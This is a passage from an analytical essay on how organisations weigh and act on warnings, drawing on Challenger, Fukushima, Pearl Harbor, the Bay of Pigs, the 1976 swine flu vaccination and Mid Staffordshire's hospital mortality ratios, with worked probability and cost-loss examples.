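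The documents from 1981 to 1985 support Vaughan's account. In reviews that many colleagues attended, the people involved gave technical reasons for accepting the damage. Some people who later opposed the launch had accepted those reasons too. Boisjoly told the Commission that he'd had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. In July 1985, after the nozzle ring failed, he wrote that flying "without fear of failure" had been a mistake and warned of a catastrophe.

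Her account fits the night before the launch less well. No shuttle had ever launched at 31°F, as the engineers pointed out, so nobody could have grown used to it. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, which is closer to gambling than to growing used to a risk. But Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the engineering, and Lund said he hadn't noticed the burden of proof shifting. The inquiry could not establish what probability of disaster any of them had in mind. The study of bankers' houses in the previous section avoided this problem by looking at what people did with their own money, but NASA's managers left no comparable evidence.

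Investigators used the concept again after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to regard such strikes as normal. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia report that drew the parallel with Challenger, so the parallel is not independent support for the theory.

### The wave that TEPCO calculated

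On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three reactors melted down. In 2002, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off that coast. In 2008, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used the assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives the figure as 15.6 metres but attributes it to the 2002 assessment instead of TEPCO's later calculation.

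The tsunami reached about 15 metres, close to the estimate. This makes the estimate look more reliable than one match can establish, since a poor method can also produce an accurate figure.

TEPCO did not build defences against a wave of that height. Its managers referred the estimate to outside engineers for further study, which was unfinished when the tsunami came. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that those responsible should have foreseen it. According to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, employees had asked for protective measures, which executives delayed and rejected.

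### When to ask for more study

Referring a warning for further study is attractive because it looks responsible and commits nobody to spending much. Sometimes it is the right choice. Suppose a sea wall costs $1 billion, a flood would cost $100 billion, and an estimate that the plant has a 1% chance of flooding each year is 50% likely to be right. A three-year study that settles the question would save $0.5 billion on average, because half the time the company would not need the wall. But it would also leave the plant unprotected for three more years, at an average cost of $1.5 billion (0.5 × 3% × $100 billion), so the company should start building now. If a flood would cost only $20 billion, the average cost of the delay would be $0.3 billion, and the company should do the study first.

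A cheap temporary precaution can make it reasonable to wait for the study even when the stakes are high. If moving the emergency generators uphill costs $50 million and prevents 90% of the loss, the average cost of the three-year delay falls from $1.5 billion to $0.2 billion, including the move. AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025) reports the claim by TEPCO's shareholders that an emergency power source on higher ground could have prevented the catastrophe.

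Several referrals of the O-ring problem for further study were of the less useful kind. In April 1984, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the final response came 15 months later, and the shuttle kept flying in the meantime. Marshall and Thiokol disagreed about how far the joint opened and agreed to a "referee" test, which they had not finished when Challenger was lost. Thiokol set up a task force on the seals in August 1985. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and complained in it of constant delays.

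To tell real inquiry from delay, an investigator can check whether the people who ordered a study set a deadline, said in advance which result would make them act, and took precautions while they waited. NASA set a deadline in 1984 but did not change the flight schedule when Thiokol missed it.

### Was the estimate good enough to require action?

Japanese courts have spent more than a decade on this question and disagreed. Prosecutors initially declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, and three former TEPCO executives stood trial for professional negligence causing death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. CNIC reports that the judges doubted whether the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, as did the Supreme Court in March 2025, after one of the three had died.

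Forty-eight shareholders brought a civil case against former executives on TEPCO's behalf and initially won. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that four of the executives had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. It ordered them to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). Six months later, the High Court upheld the acquittals in the criminal case. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* noted that this ruling was at odds with the civil one. Criminal courts usually demand stronger proof, which could explain the difference.

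On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the civil damages order against the utility's executives, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. The lower court had concluded that the tsunami estimate obliged them to act. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the High Court did not consider the experts' long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

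Other cases concerned the government and TEPCO. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees, with one judge dissenting at length. According to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026), the court dismissed appeals in nine more class actions in January 2026. Lower courts in those cases had ordered TEPCO to pay damages but rejected claims against the government. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO was again ordered to pay after a Sendai High Court ruling that October. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accident damage whether or not it was at fault, so these payments do not settle the argument about the estimate.

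Under the cost-loss rule, whether to act depends on the precaution as well as on the estimate. Taking the District Court's 13.3 trillion yen as the loss, a precaution that cost 10 billion yen and would have prevented the disaster was worth buying if the chance of such a tsunami over the plant's remaining life was above about 1 in 1,300. Even a very doubtful estimate could justify believing the chance was that high. But if the only effective precaution was to shut the plant down for years, the cost would have been far higher and the estimate would have had to be better. CNIC criticises the High Court's 2025 ruling for citing the effect of halted reactors on electricity supply and prices, but that effect is legitimate to count if a shutdown was the realistic choice.

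The judges had to decide whether particular people had committed a crime or owed more money than they could ever pay, which is a narrower question than whether TEPCO made the best decision. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents. A court could reasonably decline to ruin directors for doubting a disputed estimate, even if they should have moved the generators. The acquittals and the 2025 civil ruling therefore do not show that setting the estimate aside was reasonable. The 2022 order does not prove that it was negligent either, because the judges who made it knew about the tsunami and were at risk of hindsight bias.

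### What an inquiry leaves out

In both disasters, investigators could establish much about who had received a number and when. The Challenger commission could show that temperature appeared in an 18-page briefing but not in the chart that replaced it. No laboratory experiment could have discovered this. The commission could also check testimony against documents. Mulloy said everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that the reviews for Challenger's flight recorded it, but those reviews did not mention it.

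The Commission could not learn from the boosters alone how often NASA had treated other warnings the same way without an accident. Feynman began to investigate this by examining the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found the same lowering of standards. NASA originally let an engine fly only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack. About two thirds of the blade sets tested for longer than that had cracks. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

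No blade had broken, and Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. NASA may have been right to keep using those engines, or just lucky. If the boosters had held, there would have been no Commission or appendix, and few people outside NASA would have heard of either problem.

The same gap exists for Fukushima. TEPCO must have received other estimates of unlikely hazards and set some aside with good reason, but lawsuits and inquiries have covered mainly the one that came true. An investigator who uses such cases to judge how well leaders treat warnings is in much the same position as the managers on the eve of Challenger's launch, who looked at the seven flights with O-ring damage and left out the other sixteen.

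## Archives of intelligence and epidemic warnings, including false alarms

Government archives can fill some of the gap that accident inquiries leave, because officials file warnings whether or not the predicted event happens. But most historians who use these archives are still trying to explain a disaster, such as Japan's attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages for months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. She divided the evidence into signals, which pointed to the attack, and noise, which pointed somewhere else or nowhere. Washington had plenty of signals, but they arrived among many more irrelevant reports, and no single person saw them all. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked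 its consulate in Honolulu where ships were moored in Pearl Harbor. In hindsight this looks like target planning, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and other ports.

In *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, published in the CIA's in-house journal, A. R. Northridge instead blamed the failure largely on a faulty national stereotype. If he was right, removing the noise would not have been enough, because analysts would have misread even a clear signal.

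American analysts misread at least one warning before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. On 26 November, a naval station reported that Japan's aircraft carriers were still in home waters, and from the next day nobody intercepted any radio signals from them. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported several times that they saw no sign that the fleet had moved. But in March, two American commanders in Hawaii had written that a fast raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that the silence was therefore evidence of an attack.

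Suppose an analyst gave a 5% chance that the carriers were heading for Hawaii, and expected them to be silent 90% of the time if they were and 30% of the time if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, their silence should have raised the chance to about 14%. An attack would still have been unlikely, but putting the base on alert would have been worthwhile if a surprise attack would do more than about seven times as much harm as the alert.

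Blum and Paté-Cornell reach a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model, in which the probabilities of attack were fairly low but the consequences were serious enough to make a warning valuable. They took many of their assumptions from documents written before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which limits the influence of hindsight. The model required 103 judgements about Japan's intentions, and would have required about 776 more about ship movements if they had not used a formula. But they already knew which radio silence to study, whereas an analyst in 1941 would have had to do this work for many other possible signals too.

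### Leaders who hear the warning

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that the biggest intelligence failures usually happen after analysts have done their work. Leaders often dismiss a correct estimate because it conflicts with their beliefs or because they have no time to think about it. Betts recalls that even as a junior National Security Council staff member, he never had time to read every relevant analysis.

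He is also pessimistic about reform. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, Israeli reformers proposed six changes, including a central evaluation unit and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. The US already had a version of each, and its agencies had also failed to predict the war.

Some reforms would also make a different mistake more likely. A Senate committee blamed an intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974 partly on leaders' habit of looking at the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. In October 1973, people had made the opposite mistake, disregarding raw warning signs because analysts had concluded in their finished reports that war was unlikely. Telling leaders to trust their analysts more would have helped in 1974 but hurt in 1973. Having advisers argue opposing views has a similar drawback, because it strengthens bad arguments as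 well as good ones, and a leader who isn't an expert may struggle to tell them apart.

Most of Betts's cases are failures, so they can't show how often leaders rightly dismiss a warning. But he repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year people brought him predictions of war, and every year he denied them. He boasted that he had been wrong only twice. Those two errors were the world wars, and if he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time.

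### Counting missiles and meeting leaders

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how leaders and intelligence agencies judge whether another country is hostile. The article comes from the research behind her book *Knowing the Adversary* and draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939 and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

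She compared three explanations of how people judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they infer intentions from military strength, so a growing arsenal looks hostile. The second is that they look at actions that are hard to fake, such as an invasion or a binding treaty. The third, her own, is that leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the number of weapons the other side has.

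To test these explanations, Yarhi-Milo checked whether assessments changed when the evidence that should matter under each one changed. She also checked whether people cited that evidence in their reasoning, since the evidence and the assessments could have changed together by coincidence.

Under Carter, US intelligence agencies reported that Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos by 1980 or 1981, and they treated growing Soviet strength as a sign of growing ambition. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was suspicious of the Soviets and could have used these figures to support his view. But the table of benign, neutral and malignant Soviet behaviour he sent Carter in February 1978 did not mention military capabilities.

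Carter decided that the Soviets were expansionist only after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and thought they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as an aberration. Their disagreement suggests that a state's intentions aren't obvious even from actions that involve great sacrifice or risk.

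Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits, and by mid-1988 he and his secretary of state had largely stopped seeing the Soviet Union as expansionist. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view until mid-1989. Even five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Their overestimate of Soviet forces contributed to their overestimate of Soviet hostility.

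Neville Chamberlain's personal impression of Hitler misled him. After they met in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote that Hitler seemed like "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". But the military figures were also unreliable. In April 1938, Britain's Chiefs of Staff had estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

This is good evidence that leaders and agencies used different information, at least in these three cases. It is weaker evidence that leaders discounted capability measurements, because a count of missiles shows what a country could do but not what it wants to do. Reagan could reasonably ignore the count when judging Gorbachev's intentions, as long as he considered it when planning for the chance that he was wrong. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose judgements were right. She also notes that Britain's Foreign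 Office was mainly responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have concentrated on weapons because that was their job.

Agencies themselves sometimes deferred to leaders' impressions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said that when he briefed the president he had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not.

### A fair chance

In early 1961, the CIA was planning to land a small force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961), who head the US armed services, told the secretary of defence in a memo that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, who led the evaluation, later recalled that his team had put the odds at about three to one against. President Kennedy received the phrase without the number. He approved the invasion in April, and Castro's forces defeated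 it within three days.

The evidence complicates this popular example of the danger of vague words. The memo contains no odds, and Gray gave his figure after the invasion had failed, so hindsight bias may have made him remember worse odds than his team had in mind. The "fair chance" also referred to an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad. The planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs after the Chiefs had written their memo.

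The Chiefs also disclosed the main risk. They expected the landing to go well at first, but wrote that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The ground force had about 826 men, against Castro's army of 32,000 and militia of at least 200,000. A reader of the whole memo could have worked out that a great deal depended on the uprising.

The planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion had precise figures for how much support to expect from Cubans, but the figures were misleading. *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba*, a paper from March 1961, estimated that 25% of Cubans would actively support a well-armed force that had secured a foothold, and that no more than 20% would oppose it. According to a chronology quoted on the A-Mark Foundation's website, the CIA's own Board of National Estimates had argued in January that Castro's position was likely to grow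 stronger and that Cubans were not eager to rise against him. But the board's members did not know about the invasion, so they could not explain what their estimate meant for it.

The board's chairman, Sherman Kent, had been worrying about vague words for ten years. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a 1951 estimate in which the board called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

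With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a scale that gave each phrase a number:

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

On this scale, the Joint Chiefs would have had to write that the invasion would probably not succeed. But the scale has no phrase for chances between 12% and 20%, so an analyst could not use it to describe the boiler alarm, which meant a 15.5% chance of a crack. It also gives "unlikely" the same meaning as "probably not", while Kent's note to readers defines "unlikely" as about 25%. These faults are small, but a scale for warnings needs to be precise about low chances because many important dangers are improbable.

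Kent also wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". His opponents, whom he called "poets", thought his numbers gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted that the second point had some force. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, his colleague Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

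In a later preface to Kent's essay, the CIA wrote that his efforts "did not prevail". US intelligence agencies have since adopted a numerical scale, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) observes that people often ignore such guidelines.

### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976, an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Tests showed that he and several other soldiers had caught a virus related to one found in pigs, and scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed more than half a million Americans. In March, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford agreed, and about 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. The virus never spread widely beyond Fort Dix.

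Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the next administration's health secretary. They found that specialists agreed a pandemic was possible, but nobody made them say how likely it was. The comparison with 1918 made an estimate seem almost unnecessary, because even a small chance of so many deaths seemed enough to justify vaccinating. A politician who decided against the vaccine would also have faced severe blame if a pandemic had come.

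The warning grew stronger as it passed from advisers to senior officials. Sencer's advisers had discussed a possibility, but the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. When Ford met a group of leading scientists, he asked whether anyone disagreed with the plan, and nobody did. They could all have supported it while holding very different views of the odds, much as Kent's colleagues had when they agreed on the phrase "serious possibility".

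The officials also did not have to say what evidence would change their minds. Manufacturers needed to start making vaccine in the spring, but the government could have stockpiled it and decided later whether to use it. Russell Alexander, one of Sencer's advisers, asked what evidence would justify moving from stockpiling to vaccination, but the group did not pursue the question. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the officials for deciding more than they had to and for making no plans to reconsider.

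The summer then passed without an outbreak anywhere else, even during the southern hemisphere's flu season. This should have made a pandemic look less likely, but no one had agreed in advance that it would count as evidence, and vaccination began in October. The government stopped the vaccinations in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later estimates put the added risk at about 1 in 100,000, or some 400 cases among 40 million people.

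Making the vaccine was easier to defend than using it. If the vaccine would have prevented most of the harm from a pandemic, then even at a 2% chance of one, the $135 million Congress provided was well spent as long as that harm exceeded about $6.75 billion. A repeat of 1918 would surely have cost more. By October, though, the chance was lower, the money for the vaccine was already spent, and officials had to decide whether to expose millions of healthy people to a small risk. If the chance of a pandemic had been stated as a probability, they could have revised it before making that decision.

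### What a false alarm does to the next warning

In May 1973, Israel's Chief of Staff, David Elazar, thought an attack was more likely than his intelligence officers did, but none came. According to a personal communication cited by Betts, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with those officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right to expect an attack.

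It is reasonable for a leader to trust an adviser somewhat less after a false alarm, but to stop listening altogether is an overreaction. Suppose a leader thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good, with half of all warnings coming true, or poor, with only a tenth coming true. The adviser's next warning has a 30% chance of being right. If it proves false, the leader should lower the chance that the adviser is good to 36%, and the chance that the following warning is right to 24%. The leader should then be a little slower to act, because under the cost-loss rule the harm now has to be 4.1 times the cost of the precaution, up from 3.3.

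An adviser who gives a probability is better protected against losing credibility when the event does not happen. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a pandemic at 10%, and the leader suspects it is 1%. If the leader thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, a year without a pandemic lowers confidence in the adviser's figure only from 50% to 48%. If Sencer had given odds of 1 in 10, the absence of a pandemic would have been the result he expected. Instead, the experts appeared to have been wrong, and Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials had paid too little attention to how this would affect their agencies' credibility.

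The damage false alarms do in general is hard to judge, because Elazar's case is a single recollection and the Hurricane Bertha study found little effect. Even so, accusations of crying wolf are common, and critics have made them against people who test AI systems.

It can also be unfair to call a warning a false alarm, because a good warning may prompt an army to mobilise and the enemy to call off its attack. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that such successes may go unnoticed even inside the government. Vaccination cannot explain the absence of a swine flu epidemic, because the virus had failed to spread for months before anyone received the vaccine. It is less clear whether Elazar's warning in May 1973 was a false alarm or helped prevent an attack.

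## Routine monitoring: hospital death rates and bank risk limits

Unlike accident inquiries, the routine records of hospitals and banks include worrying figures that turned out to mean little. Researchers can also use these records to compare the responses of many different organisations.

### Observed and expected deaths

A hospital that treats many frail patients will have many deaths even if its care is excellent. To allow for this, statisticians use national records to estimate each patient's risk of dying from such things as age, diagnosis and other illnesses. The sum of these risks is the number of deaths the hospital would have if its patients died at the national rate. The standardised mortality ratio compares this with what happened:

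ratio = observed deaths / expected deaths × 100

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 500 with a 10% risk. It should expect 70 deaths (20 + 50). If 84 patients die, its ratio is 120 (84 ÷ 70 × 100). A ratio of 100 means that its death rate is average for patients like these, not that its care is good.

The best-known English version comes from a unit that Brian Jarman, a doctor and professor, founded at Imperial College London. This version covers 56 groups of diagnoses that account for about 80% of hospital deaths. A linked company, Dr Foster Intelligence, published the ratios of named hospitals in an annual guide.

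### Mid Staffordshire

In April 2007, the guide gave Mid Staffordshire, a National Health Service trust that ran hospitals in Stafford and Cannock, a ratio of 127 for 2005–06. This was the fourth highest in England, and the trust had expected 114. Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010) recounts that the board initially blamed errors in coding, which turns doctors' notes into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. If clerks leave out a patient's heart disease, the estimate of that patient's risk is too low, and the hospital's ratio is too high.

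The board had good reason to suspect the coding. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), auditors checked 300 cases from the summer of 2007 and found that the trust had coded only 72% of main diagnoses and 60% of secondary ones correctly. These results put it in the worst quarter of trusts. The audit covered areas such as eye surgery and paediatrics, where few patients die, so it is only indirect evidence about the ratio. The trust's staff also re-examined 15 deaths recorded under fainting or abdominal pain and changed the diagnosis in 12.

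But they were checking the codes, not whether the patients had received good care. The corrections also could not explain much of the excess. Even if each had added a whole expected death, they would have added only 12, and the trust was having at least 130 more deaths a year than expected.

In June 2007, the board also heard that only 1.3% of the trust's patients had died, below the national range of 1.5% to 3%, and concluded that there was no obvious major problem. This simpler figure was misleading because it combined emergency patients with routine patients, who rarely die. If a hospital has 10,000 emergency patients, of whom 6% die, and 30,000 routine patients, of whom none do, its overall death rate is 1.5%. Jarman later calculated that the trust's death rate among unplanned admissions in 2006–07 was 30% above the national average.

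Dr Foster Intelligence had encouraged the focus on coding by writing to the trust that weak coding was a possible explanation and offering to help it submit corrected data. One of the company's founders later said that coding alone was extremely unlikely to explain such a high ratio, but the company did not tell the trust this. It had reasons to be tactful, since it had just apologised for giving too little notice of the new figure and it sold the trust a monitoring service.

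The regional health authority overseeing Mid Staffordshire had six of the ten trusts with the highest ratios in England. It met five of them within weeks, and all five said that coding was a significant factor and that they had found no bad practice. The authority then commissioned a year-long study from the University of Birmingham on whether the ratio was reliable. Meanwhile, in February 2008, Mid Staffordshire became a foundation trust, which gave it more independence. The authority had supported its application without mentioning the ratio.

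The national regulator, the Healthcare Commission, was more persistent. From July 2007 it received or generated a series of alerts, each indicating that deaths from one condition or operation at the trust looked unusually high. It asked for explanations, and the trust replied late, in little detail or not at all. A single alert was weak evidence, since only eight of the 87 alerts from across England that regulators had closed by August 2010 had led to further action. However, all eight concerned Mid Staffordshire. The Healthcare Commission calculated that the trust had a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of getting so many alerts if all of them were false alarms.

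The Commission also tested the trust's explanation by comparing unadjusted death rates, which missing codes cannot affect. The trust's rate for adult emergency patients was significantly high in all three years examined. An unadjusted rate can be high because patients are older or sicker, but the adjusted rate was high too. Deaths within 30 days of admission were also high, wherever they happened, so the result did not depend on patients staying in hospital longer before they died. Planned admissions gave no cause for concern.

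When the Commission's staff visited, they found receptionists with no clinical training assessing patients in the emergency department. On another unit, nurses could not read the heart monitors and had sometimes turned them off. In the 2007 national inpatient survey, the trust was in the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions.

The trust had by then begun to review deaths, but not very critically. Its doctors looked at 35 deaths from two weeks in October 2007 and judged 34 predictable. The Commission's advisers reread the notes for eight of these patients. They thought only two of the eight deaths were predictable, where the trust had said seven, and they found some substandard care in every case. According to the notes, one patient spent four hours in a soiled bed, yet the trust had recorded no problem with that patient's care.

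Knowing about the high death rate may have made the advisers stricter. A review of earlier research, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, warns that hindsight bias can affect reviewers in this way. But this bias cannot explain the soiled bed, which was already recorded in the notes.

Robert Francis, a barrister, then led two inquiries. In February 2010 he backed the Commission's findings. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* describes his 2013 report on why so many agencies had failed to protect patients despite clear warning signs.

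### The case against the ratio

Some of the Birmingham researchers published their criticism in March 2009, the same month as the Commission's report. In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) argue that adjusting for patients' risks can make a comparison less fair than using the unadjusted figures.

In a hypothetical example, two identical hospitals each have 7,000 patients and 1,500 deaths. One records every patient's other illnesses correctly, so its expected deaths are 1,500 and its ratio (actual deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100) is 100. The other leaves many of them out, which makes its patients look healthier than they are, so its expected deaths fall to 743 and its ratio rises to 202. The ratios make the second hospital look twice as deadly, although the raw death counts correctly show no difference.

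The ratio can also mislead when the records are accurate. Emergency patients are usually very ill, so the formula gives them a high risk. If a hospital often admits people with minor injuries as emergencies, its expected deaths will be too high and its ratio too low. Mohammed and colleagues use the term "constant risk fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a factor such as "emergency" carries the same risk at every hospital.

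They tested for this with about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals in the region, including Mid Staffordshire. They found no inconsistency between hospitals for sex and deprivation, but they did for the score for other illnesses. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio, 88, had the highest average score, 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the three with high ratios averaged about 1 or less. The inconsistency shrank as all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses, as would be expected if coding had caused it.

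Emergency admission caused larger discrepancies. At Mid Staffordshire in 2006–07, being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by 355% more than the formula allowed for. The trust may have admitted people differently, or its emergency care may have been bad. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can separate such explanations. What the Commission found on its visits supports the second explanation. But even the hospital with a ratio of 88 had a discrepancy of at least 38%, so poor care is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

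Coding can greatly change the ratio at one hospital even if it makes little difference at most others. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving patients' other illnesses out of the calculation changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of trusts. Mid Staffordshire kept poor records, so it was more likely than most to be one of them. But its ratio for 2005–06 remained high, between 116 and 127, under every method that Jarman's group tried.

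Mohammed and colleagues conclude that it is "less than credible" to claim that differences in the ratio reflect quality of care. Black argues in *Assessing the quality of hospitals* that the ratio is not valid or reliable enough for judging hospitals. The review of earlier research found inconsistent evidence that hospitals with high adjusted death rates give worse care, partly because different adjustment methods identify different hospitals as having high rates.

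These are strong reasons not to rank hospitals by the ratio or punish them for it, but weaker reasons to ignore it. Suppose 10% of hospitals have seriously poor care, and that 40% of these and 10% of the others have a ratio above 120. Most high ratios would then be misleading, but 31% of the hospitals with one would have seriously poor care (0.04/0.13), about three times the overall rate.

On the same assumptions, 7% of hospitals without a high ratio also have poor care, so a lower ratio is little reassurance. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* points out that in 2009 Dr Foster's guide listed Mid Staffordshire among the five most improved trusts at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling". On Jarman's figures, the trust's ratio fell from 113 in 2007–08 to 92 in 2008–09. About 15 of those 21 points came from fewer deaths and the rest from a rise in the number of deaths expected.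 Jarman suspected that changes in coding had lowered the ratio, especially greater use of the code for palliative care, which raises a patient's expected risk. The trust denied manipulating its data, and Francis did not find that it had. The trust had questioned its coding when the ratio was 127, and it had as much reason to do so when the ratio was 92.

### How many people died?

Full Fact described the failings as having "resulted in up to 1200 deaths" between 2005 and 2009. In figures that Jarman gave the first inquiry, observed deaths exceeded expected deaths by 492 in the three years to March 2008. The excess reaches 1,197 only if the count starts in 1996. A later version of his figures gives an excess of 400 for the same three years, and 330 if it includes 2008–09, when the trust had 70 fewer deaths than expected.

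None of these figures is a count of people killed by bad care, because some of the excess may come from bad coding or from illnesses that the formula missed. The excess may also leave out some avoidable deaths, because expected deaths are based on the national average, which includes deaths from the usual amount of bad care. A hospital whose patients are a little healthier than the formula assumes could cause dozens of deaths and still have a ratio of 100. In May 2008, the Commission was worried enough about the emergency department to demand urgent action, though the trust's ratio that year was 92.

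Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012) built a model to estimate how much of the variation in ratios comes from preventable deaths, and concluded that the ratio is a poor proxy for them (*Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*). Jarman, who invented the ratio, also told the inquiry that it cannot give the number of avoidable deaths, and that experts would have to read the patients' notes to determine it. The dispute over excess deaths is therefore partly about a claim that Jarman did not make. A manager who rejected the figure of 1,200 could still have good reason to look at the wards.

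### Questioning the number and checking the wards

Francis thought it reasonable for the health authority to commission a study of the ratio, and he did not blame the academics for its limits. He criticized the authority and the trust for putting most of their effort into the statistics when they should also have been looking urgently at care.

As with the tsunami estimate, waiting for a study was risky. If there is a 31% chance that care is poor, as in the example above, and poor care kills 20 patients a year, waiting a year leads to about six deaths on average. Even a 5% chance leads to one, so a sceptic should still want a few unannounced visits and a review of some patients' notes.

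The Birmingham study included some checks on care, but they were poorly suited to Mid Staffordshire. The researchers could not recruit enough nurses to finish the work. The two conditions they examined had mortality ratios of 109 and 113 at the trust, while its ratio for abdominal pain was above 200.

They learned more at George Eliot Hospital, which had an even higher overall ratio. Reviewers read the notes of 231 patients there who had died despite being at low risk. They found problems that may have contributed to the death in 69 cases, and problems that had caused it in another seven. Without similar reviews at hospitals with low ratios, it is hard to say whether this was unusual. But the hospital could now correct specific faults, such as infections caught on its wards, without settling the dispute over the ratio.

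One good way to question a hospital's mortality ratio is to plot observed and expected deaths separately, as Mohammed and Stevens (2013) did in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* for a trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118. If expected deaths have fallen while observed deaths have stayed steady, the coding or the mix of patients has probably changed. If observed deaths have risen, it is more urgent to look at the wards.

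In Jarman's original figures, Mid Staffordshire's mortality ratio rose from 124 in 2005–06 to 127 in 2006–07. Observed deaths fell slightly, from 878 to 870, while expected deaths fell from 707 to 683. Because expected deaths fell even though admissions rose by 18%, the trust would have been right to suspect that its data caused the increase in the ratio. But that increase was only 3 points, and the ratio had been above 100 every year since 1997.

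### Lehman's limits

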